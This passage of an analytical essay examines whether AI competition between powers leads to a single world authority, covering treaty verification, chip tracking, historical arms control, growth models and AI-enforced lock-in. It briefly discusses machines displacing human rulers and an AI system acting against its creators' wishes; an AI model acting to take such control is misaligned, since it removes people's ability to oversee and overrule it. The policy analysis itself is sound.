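A power can also start a war because it is falling behind. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but once it was stronger nobody could have made it keep the promise. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. A country that kept people in charge and watched its rival automate would be in Germany's position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's obstacles to superintelligence and considers the inability to commit the greater danger.

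The rising power can sometimes solve this by giving away part of its new strength. European states used to do so with territory, and an automating country could in principle share chips or software. But reassuring its rival might require giving up most of what it had gained.

### Inspectors

Inspection is the obvious remedy for private information. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No equivalent test exists for AI, because researchers can't yet examine a model and predict how it will behave in a way that other experts would all accept.

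A limit on automation would be especially hard to inspect, because it concerns whether people can really overturn a decision. An official who approves everything may look like one who weighs each case. Inspectors could tell them apart by planting flawed proposals, the test Pistillo and colleagues suggest for AI companies, but few governments would let a rival do that inside their military command.

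*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) traces this reluctance to a general trade-off described by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not enough to help an enemy attack it, and often no arrangement does both. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is used across so much of an economy that inspectors would learn far too much. Governments could tolerate nuclear inspections because a visit to a power station reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

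Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks. Inspectors would then at least know where to look, though they could not tell from the hardware who made the final decisions. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a ban on developing superintelligence. They expect such projects to stand out from ordinary AI work, and governments could keep them separate from military computers.

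Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for enforcing limits on advanced AI. They expect inspectors to be able to control the chips in monitored sites, since inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. They also think new chips can be tracked, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment and memory they require. The main difficulty is finding chips that a country has already hidden.

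The research group Epoch AI has located just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide a large one under the sea, and whether it could be detected by its heat, sound or appearance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that evaders may also learn what to avoid from research on detection.

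A system that makes decisions for a government could run on a few racks of chips, far too few for a satellite to detect. Limits on chips might slow the development of better machines, but they would do little to stop a government from obeying the machines it already had.

### Deposits and jointly built machines

For commitment problems, Assadi suggests escrow, in which each party places a large deposit with a third party and forfeits it by breaking the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for environmental treaties. In the two-power game, escrow adds the expected penalty to L. If L is 0.5 and inspectors catch four cheats out of five, a deposit of 0.625 raises the total to 1, and any larger deposit makes automating first unprofitable. A deposit of more than 1.875 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

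A threat of sabotage would have a similar effect. Fujimoto and Benz mention a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole dominance through AI. But neither penalty would deter a power that expected automation to make it strong enough to seize its deposit or defend its data centres.

Rivals might instead jointly build machines to enforce their agreement. Assadi takes the idea of such "treaty bots" from Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Machines that no party could redirect would make the agreement much harder to break, as long as no party had tampered with them during construction.

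The 2015 Underhanded C Contest suggests how hard it would be to check whether independent powers were keeping an agreement. The contest asks programmers to write code that looks innocent to expert judges but does something malicious. That year the organizers worked with the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative on an imaginary disarmament treaty. Two countries had agreed to verify warheads with a detector whose software would output only "yes" or "no", so that inspectors learned no design secrets. Contestants had to write software that passed its tests but then reported fake warheads as real. The winning program changed how many bytes of data the detector analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used the trick to get credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept.

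Assadi notes that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does. Even then, the parties could misunderstand what had been proved. The contest program was also tiny compared with the software a treaty bot would need, and a power with better AI than its partner might hide a flaw that the partner's AI couldn't find.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

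Even good inspectors need time to detect a violation. If two powers start out equal and one secretly automates, its lead grows as e^(gt), where g is the difference between their growth rates and t is the time since it automated.

| Gap in annual growth | Lead after six undetected months | Time to a 10% lead | Time to become twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.5% | 23 months | 14 years |
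| 50 points | 28% | 10 weeks | 17 months |
| 200 points | 172% | 17 days | 4 months |

With a gap of five points, yearly inspections would probably be enough. With a gap of 50, a cheat that went undetected for six months would be 28% ahead, or 45% ahead if the other parties then spent three months agreeing on a response. They could respond faster if they kept their own automated systems built but switched off, though everyone could then also cheat at short notice.

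An economy growing 50 percentage points faster than its neighbours would be hard to hide for long, because it would need far more power and raw materials. But secretly automating a military command might not affect growth at all, and the advantage might not show until a war.

### Three treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and foam that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs as successful coordination without a world government. The temptation to cheat was small because chemical companies could make substitutes, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

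Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, another team traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Exposing the cheating took about six years, even though anyone could sample the air for evidence. The delay did limited harm because the producers gained only a cheaper way to make foam.

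The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deals with a much greater temptation. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Alliances are part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Iraq, which stayed in, hid a weapons programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

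The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons. A limit on automation could not exempt the five strongest powers, because competition among them is the main reason anyone would automate. The better parallel is between chips and nuclear material. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make without large, visible plants, and advanced AI currently needs chips from a few factories.

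The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it run by a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation but lacked firm proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

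The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet scientists believed it was cheating too because they couldn't see that it had stopped.

A limit on who makes a government's highest decisions would most resemble the Biological Weapons Convention. A vaccine laboratory can also grow weapons, and an AI adviser can become the real ruler without any change in its hardware. Both violations can happen inside ordinary buildings and depend on what people do there. The limit on AI rule would be harder to keep than the convention. Many generals doubted that germs were useful in battle, so most countries gave up little by renouncing them, whereas automation might help a government with nearly everything it does. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for about 15 years. With a growth gap of 50 points, a government that hid its violation for a tenth of that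 time would more than double in size relative to its rivals.

### The position in late 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no inspections or penalties, so the most it can do is strengthen each side's confidence in the other. Older nuclear restraints have since weakened. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

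Government experts have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2017, under a convention on conventional arms. They work by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. The talks are also mostly about machines that select and attack targets, and a country could keep humans in control of every weapon while letting a machine decide when to go to war.

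Limits on superintelligence have more public support. Roussel and colleagues describe an October 2025 statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. In a poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

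Several AI company leaders have also said they would support slowing down. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had already asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. A government could permit an agreement between companies in its own country or impose the same limit on all of them, but rival countries have no authority above them that could do the same.

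Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to *Reason* magazine, it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. A national ban makes sense in the two-power game if L is above 2, or if it leads the rival to adopt one too. If L is below 1, the rival will automate alone.

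Reuters reported that President Donald Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. If he meant it, he was thinking like a player in the trust dilemma, and an agreement with China might satisfy him if each side could check on the other.

### When a treaty becomes a singleton

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, has the power to block any threat to its supremacy and to control its domain. None of these arrangements has those powers. A party can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice.

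A treaty could gain those powers gradually. At first its inspectors might only report violations and let the members decide how to respond. The members might then create a joint force strong enough to stop any one of them, much as the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority. If no member could withdraw its contribution and no likely coalition could defeat the force, the treaty would have secured its own supremacy. It would also need access to every important computer and command system, and that access is arguably control over a major feature of the world, even if the treaty never collected taxes.

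A useful test is whether the other members could stop the strongest one from automating its government. If they could only protest, impose sanctions or automate too, the members would still be independent powers. If the joint force would certainly stop it, the civilization would have a singleton, even if its members still called themselves sovereign.

How strict a treaty must be depends on how harsh the competition is. If differences in growth are small and governments fear their own machines, inspections and the threat of retaliation may be enough. Premise 3, that only a singleton can end the competition, would then be false. If a few months of cheating could bring a decisive lead, only a force that no member can escape is likely to work. That would make Premise 3 true, although the powers would have built their singleton by agreement.

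If that force consisted of treaty bots, the members would also have to decide who could switch them off. If nobody could, machines would have the final say in the civilization, which the members had signed the treaty to prevent. If any single member could, the bots would bind no one. The members could require a unanimous vote, so that living beings could overturn any decision together but no government could do so alone. But then one government could keep a faulty machine running because the fault suited it. Requiring only a large majority would make the machine easier to switch off, but that majority could also use its power to free itself from the treaty.

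## Estimating whether a single authority would form

A singleton could form by treaty if several powers built a joint force that none of them could resist. One power could also create a singleton without the others' consent, by outgrowing and conquering them or by gaining a decisive lead in AI. Or a singleton might form without anyone planning it, if all cultures came to share the same values or a moral code spread until nobody could risk breaking it.

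Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton by one route or another. He considers this "more likely true than not".

### The trend towards larger states

Bostrom argues that, throughout history, people have organized themselves on ever larger scales. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently states have formed regional alliances and international bodies. If the trend continues, it ends with a single unit. Assadi sees a similar trend in the history of life, from single cells to sponges, then animals with specialized organs, then ant colonies and wolf packs.

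But Assadi also observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that even after the Cold War, other nations and corporations were strong enough to check the United States.

The lack of a precedent is not very strong evidence. Before the telegraph, an order could take months to cross an empire, so no ancient ruler could have governed the planet. The trend is also imperfect evidence. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because colonial empires broke up. The last step would also differ from the earlier ones. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that states federate when they face a military threat from outside or want to pose one. A world state would have no outsiders to unite against, unless people came to see their own machines as outsiders.

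The singleton hypothesis has no deadline, which makes it easier to accept. Suppose a singleton has a 10% chance of forming in any century and lasts once formed. The chance of having one within a thousand years is then 65%. However, if automation is quick, a singleton might form too late to keep living beings in charge. Nobody knows the real rates, but if each decade brought a 2% chance of a singleton and a 10% chance that competition removes living beings from the highest decisions, the singleton would come first only about one time in six.

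### The Baruch Plan

Today's international bodies have little power to compel anyone. As Assadi notes, the International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it can't use force. The European Union has probably gone furthest in pooling authority by consent, yet its members keep their own armies and can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

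Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could build support for something stronger, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. The atomic bomb tested this idea. On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005) and presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

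Baruch had started from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the report's proposal for an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world. The Authority would also do advanced research, because inspectors who fell behind might not recognize a threat. It would spread its plants across many countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

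Baruch gave private companies more of the mining and added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, possibly including atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, and the plan set no date for it to stop making them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets from the survey and then withdrawn without losing much.

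Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with every country first destroying its atomic weapons within three months. The veto would stay, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several obstacles would have been enough to make the plan fail. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections, which might have shown the Americans what to attack. American support was shallow, partly because officials expected their monopoly on the bomb to last. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry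 to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch fought hardest to abolish the veto, but Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. This is also why the Authority would not have been a singleton. It would have controlled the world's uranium, but it would have had no force of its own that could stop the United States or the Soviet Union.

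Neither side had much reason to compromise when the plan was proposed, because the Americans expected to stay ahead and Stalin expected to catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal powers might have found a symmetrical deal more easily. By the time the two sides were roughly equal, however, each had thousands of warheads, and neither could have been sure of finding all of the other's. An earlier agreement would have avoided that problem, but the danger was still hypothetical then. In 1944, a year before the first test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. He failed to persuade them, and Roosevelt began to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

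The leading powers in AI are more evenly matched than the atomic powers were in 1946, which should make a symmetrical deal easier. But private companies develop most AI and already earn money from it, whereas atomic energy had almost no commercial users to object to international ownership. AI has also caused nothing as frightening as Hiroshima, and even after Hiroshima governments did not agree to international ownership of atomic energy.

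### Shared norms and self-enforcing codes

A looser kind of world authority may already exist. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), Robin Hanson asks why so many countries regulate the same things in the same way when they could gain by differing. His examples include nuclear power, aircraft, human cloning and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He also points to early 2020, when public health authorities planned to treat the new coronavirus much as they had treated earlier viruses. Elites around the world then discussed it, and most countries adopted lockdowns and masks.

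Hanson's explanation is that regulators get far more blame for a failure if they have departed from what everyone else is doing. He compares this to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they agree, and then anyone who resists loses status. Assadi reports Hanson's suggestion that a merged global elite could gradually become something like a world government.

One of Hanson's readers replied that regulators might converge because they all learn the same best practices. Hanson added that the first few countries to adopt a technology set rules that later ones copy. Neither explanation requires a global authority. The consensus also has exceptions that a singleton could have prevented. Sweden avoided a general lockdown in 2020, and France has generated most of its electricity with nuclear reactors for decades.

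The consensus is probably weakest where countries compete most. A country loses little military strength by banning human cloning, but no shared norm has kept the great powers from racing to build AI. In a later essay, *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson says people are willing to indulge forager-style morals because they are rich, healthy and at peace. If he is right, the consensus would weaken just as governments began to fear that their rivals would overtake them.

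Values might still converge over a longer period. Assadi gives three ways this could happen. Many moral disagreements may be disagreements about facts, which better evidence could settle. There may be moral truths that people can discover as they discover the laws of physics. Or people who reflect carefully on their own values may come to hold the same ones. None of these is well established, and none would necessarily help biological beings stay in charge, since everyone might come to agree that machines should rule. Governments could also share a value and still have different interests, as when each cares most about its own country's safety.

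A self-enforcing moral code needs less agreement. Suppose that following it costs a country 2% of its income, and that favourable trade among followers would add 10% if everyone joined. If the gain is proportional to followers' share of world trade, joining pays once that share passes a fifth, and the remaining countries then join out of self-interest. Reaching a fifth is the hard part, because until then followers lose more income than they gain.

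A code that kept people in charge might also become more expensive over time. If it lowered a country's annual growth by half a percentage point, the accumulated loss would outweigh the 10% trade benefit after about 19 years, even if every other country still followed the code. The countries following the code would then need heavier penalties for leaving, and enough strength to impose them.

### Outgrowing the rest

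Conquest becomes easier if one country's economy grows much faster than the others'. Suppose a country with 15% of world output grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. After t years the ratio of its output to everyone else's is

(15/85) × (1.30/1.03)^t

After about 20 years, it produces 95% of world output, or 19 times as much as the rest of the world combined. By then its economy is nearly 200 times its original size, while the rest of the world's has less than doubled.

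A growth rate of 30% would be extraordinary, but some people close to the AI industry expect that much or more. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites forecasts of 10 to 15% from Dario Amodei and 30% or more from Leopold Aschenbrenner. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economies that double, which the article interprets as 100% growth a year. In the table, the country starts with 15% of world output and the rest of the world grows 3% a year. The last column assumes that after three years the rest of the world learns to match the country's growth rate.

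| Leader's annual growth | Years to half of world output | Years to 95% | Final share if the others match its growth after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 71 | 18% |
| 15% | 16 | 42 | 20% |
| 30% | 7.5 | 20 | 26% |
| 100% | 2.6 | 7 | 56% |

Rivals could do a lot in 20 years. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested atomic bombs within 20 years of Hiroshima. In the 30% case, the other countries together still produce more than the leader for the first seven and a half years. They could refuse to sell it materials, pool their research, sabotage its data centres or go to war before they fell further behind. Copying the leader's methods may be the most effective response, since the leader ends up with about a quarter of world output if its methods spread after three years.

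Even 95% of output might not be enough to establish a single world authority. Assadi points out that a coalition with the other 5% could still have considerable leverage if it had nuclear weapons. But a country that alone could shoot down nuclear missiles might conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the world's largest economy and its only atomic bombs, and still did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe record that several American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for using or threatening force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. But Americans were tired of war, and planners expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning much of Europe. The United States also had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and it didn't know where many of the targets were.

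Britain's rise during the industrial revolution is the usual precedent for one country pulling ahead. Assadi puts Britain's share of world output at about 1% before and about 15% after, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. On those figures, Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take a country from 15% to only about 76%, not 95%. The figures for Britain are also uncertain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that its share rose only from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870.

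Britain never came close to ruling the world, though its empire eventually covered about a quarter of the world's land. It also failed to keep its manufacturing methods secret. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machines there largely from memory. By 1913 the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain.

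### A decisive lead in AI

AI could give a leader an advantage that steam engines did not. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that once machines can do all work, output can be turned directly into more workers, so growth itself may speed up as an economy gets larger. In a simple version, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

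Here Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and they don't trade. By the time the larger bloc has grown 36-fold, it has 95% of the total, and the smaller one has less than tripled. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

If countries with most of the world's output traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow any single country that didn't trade with them. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter at market exchange rates, but Forethought calculates that an eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world, which it estimates for industrial Britain, would raise the US share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than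 half.

Members of such a bloc would have reason to worry that a majority of them could later form a new bloc against the rest. If 100 people each owned an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding promise might prevent this, and if the bloc were a single country, its government could forbid it.

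Forethought considers copying the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. An American company with the best AI would want to sell its services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. German workers might use its AI to build better robots in their own factories, and each generation of robots would then build the next one in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A country that managed this could then make its temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth.

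Copying may become harder if machines replace human researchers, since there will be fewer people to bribe, recruit or hire away. Even a single company might try to outgrow the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories that can reproduce themselves. If they double every month for nine months, they will be worth $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Forethought originally estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after machines match human workers, which would make this impossible, but later added that faster doubling was more plausible than it had assumed. The company would also need its own government not to intervene.

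No country or company had a lead of that kind in late 2026. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. Models from OpenAI and Google and another Anthropic model scored 53.

Moonshot has since released Kimi's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computers can run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December, and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a longer lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on public ones. The private tests may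 be the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

All these figures compare released models, and a company could have a much stronger one in its laboratory. Chinese developers also have plenty of researchers to close a gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones.

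A four-month lead would not bring economic dominance at any growth rate in the table. At 30% a year, a country with 15% of world output would reach only 16% before its rivals caught up. To reach 95% in four months, its output would have to double relative to everyone else's about every 18 days. The lead could matter more if AI research sped up. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, which might be enough for a decisive military or cyber advantage.

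Governments are already acting as though coming first in AI matters. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) discusses whether AI could separate rich and poor countries as the industrial revolution did, and quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) writes that an AI singleton might end war, but warns that it might also trigger a catastrophic war between those who have one and those still trying to build one.

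### What the race rewards

Governments that federate by consent can keep their parliaments and courts, and can reserve the highest decisions for biological beings in the founding treaty. A country that becomes the single world authority through growth or a lead in AI has to outpace every other country first, and it gains speed each time it removes a delay caused by waiting for people to decide.

Full automation adds little growth if people would otherwise make only a few large decisions. If leaving those decisions to people slowed a country's growth from 30% to 29.7% a year, its economy after 20 years would be less than 5% smaller than that of a fully automated rival that started equal. So a country could keep living beings in charge and still win a long economic contest.

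A close technological race leaves less time for debate. A country with a 93-day lead that spent a month debating each new generation of machines would use up a third of its lead on the first debate. Roussel and colleagues found that a country ahead in the race may pause because it would probably win anyway, but this applies only if the lead is large. When developers are as close together as they were in late 2026, they are under pressure to skip the debate.

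Forethought thinks an effort to keep technology from spreading is more likely if a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to automate the government and much of the economy. In a democracy, companies would lobby to sell their AI abroad, and voters might object to impoverishing friendly countries. If a small group did seize power, biological beings would still be in charge as long as the group could overrule its machines, but it would have removed most of the officials, soldiers and managers who could help it do so. Assadi adds that the single authority might be an AI system acting against its creators' wishes rather than a government.

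Biological control may still require a single world authority, but racing to become that authority is a poor way to protect biological control. A country that tried would first have to take people out of charge and promise to put them back after it had won. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, because no rival would be left with the power to enforce the promise.

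## Estimating whether it would last and who would rule it

A singleton with living beings in its highest offices could break up, which would restart the competition between independent powers. It could also last for ages while its living rulers lost the power to overrule their machines. A singleton protects biological control only if it avoids both outcomes, and some measures that would prevent a breakup would make it easier for machines to take over.

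### How small the annual risk must be

If a singleton has the same chance r of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)^t. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having collapsed, is about 0.693/r.

| Annual risk of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | practically zero |
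| 0.1% | about 700 years | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.01% | about 7,000 years | 90% | practically zero |
| 7 in 10 million | about a million years | 99.9% | just under 50% |

No state has come near the last row. In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted an average of about 220 years, in a pattern that fits a constant annual risk of collapse of about 0.45%. One-party states are too recent to provide much evidence of how long they can last. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years, Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party held the presidency for 71, and the Chinese Communist Party has been in power for 77.

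Foreign enemies destroyed many of the empires, and a singleton would have no foreign enemies. But if outsiders caused half the collapses, removing them would only double the half-life, from about 150 years to about 300.

A long record of success wouldn't prove that a singleton will last, either. A singleton with a 0.3% annual risk of collapse would have a 5% chance of lasting 1,000 years, so surviving that long would be good evidence only against higher risks. Ruling out annual risks above 7 in 10 million in the same way would take more than four million years. Anyone who expects a singleton to last that long must therefore rely on an argument about how it works.

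Uncertainty about the annual risk that a singleton will end makes it more likely to last a very long time than the average risk would suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the annual risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that some new technology has cut it to one in 100 million. The average is 0.09%, and a singleton with that risk would almost certainly not last a million years. But the actual chance of lasting that long is about 10%, nearly all of it from the case in which the technology works.

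### How machines could keep it stable

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe such a technology in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means machines that can do nearly all the work people do. Lock-in means some feature of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and run institutions that pursued those values for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

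Governments now depend on officials and soldiers who may refuse an order, take a bribe or join a revolt. Machines that reliably shared the founders' aims could replace all of these people, and the founders could have other machines watch them. Along with a written constitution, whose meaning later generations would dispute, the founders could leave stored AI systems that understood what they had wanted. Later generations could load a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up. Assadi adds that if the goals of such systems drifted, people might be able to reset them to an earlier state.

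Digital copies are also easy to protect against accidents. Suppose a singleton keeps its founding values in 11 places, compares the copies every year and restores any that differ from the majority. Even if each copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, the chance that six or more are corrupted in the same year is about 4 in 10 billion, so the values would have a half-life of more than a billion years. This assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the software that compares them, or an official with access to every site, could corrupt all 11 at once.

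Succession is a third cause of change that machines could remove, because they need not age or die. Assadi notes that if medicine could stop people from ageing, biological leaders could also stay in office indefinitely. Only this mechanism would keep the government both stable and biological without relying on machines for enforcement, though it would probably suit a dictatorship better than a republic.

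Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent any challenge from within. He also points out that cryptography could make some centralized singletons harder to form, because people who can hide their plans from the government can organize against it.

Machine enforcement is a problem for biological control. If the machines carry out the founders' wishes and block all later changes, the singleton is fully automated, even if everyone still likes the founders' values.

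The founders could instead lock in a procedure. Machines would obey a council of living people on everything except giving up control, and would block any attempt to abolish the council or transfer its powers to a machine. Germany's constitution contains a similar rule, which forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But the machines would have to judge when someone had broken the rule. If they could decide whether a councillor understood a bill, or whether an adviser had too much influence, they would have a great deal of power over the council.

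### Decay without rivals

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson argues that many complex systems become harder to change as they age. When programmers add features to large software systems, they link parts that used to be separate, so each later change takes more work, and eventually someone has to write a replacement from scratch. Laws become harder to change in much the same way as they accumulate. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, though they are no more likely to disappear in a given year. Hanson contrasts these with biospheres and competitive industries, where new species or firms can replace those that stop adapting.

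Hanson leaves open which group a world government would belong to. Decay is a concern for a singleton because competition can't replace it. Hanson also expects large governments with little outside competition to be freer to focus on internal conflicts, suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

He cites a study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), which found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Arbesman found no such rise among empires, so the evidence that states decay with age is mixed. Neither study found that states become safer as they age, which a singleton would have to do to last a million years.

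A decayed government may last a long time if nobody can replace it. In a comment on an Econlib (2005) post about totalitarianism, Tim Worstall cited ancient Egypt as a state that lasted because little from outside pushed it to change. He thought a world government would have the same problem, since its subjects would have nothing to compare it with.

Decay may therefore threaten living rulers more than it threatens the singleton. If a tangled legal code kept officials from getting anything done, they would be tempted to let machines simplify it. The Roman emperor Justinian had his empire's laws reorganized in the sixth century, and machines could do that every year. Machines could also keep a very complex code working without simplifying it. After a few generations, perhaps no living official would understand the laws well enough to change them. Hanson asks whether keeping a world government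 simple and modular would prevent decay. It would at least help people stay in charge, because they need to understand a decision to overturn it.

### Competition inside a singleton

A single world authority ends competition between independent powers, but its ministries still compete for money, its companies for customers and its factions for office. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face pressure to reduce human involvement. For example, a minister who lets machines write and approve plans can submit ten proposals in the time a more careful colleague takes to read one. If the treasury rewards quick results, the careful minister loses funding to the faster one.

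Suppose 5% of officials secretly let machines make their decisions, and doing so makes them 20% more likely to be promoted in each round. If new recruits copy the people who are promoted, the ratio of delegators to other officials grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After 16 rounds, or about 65 years with a round every four years, about half of all officials are delegators.

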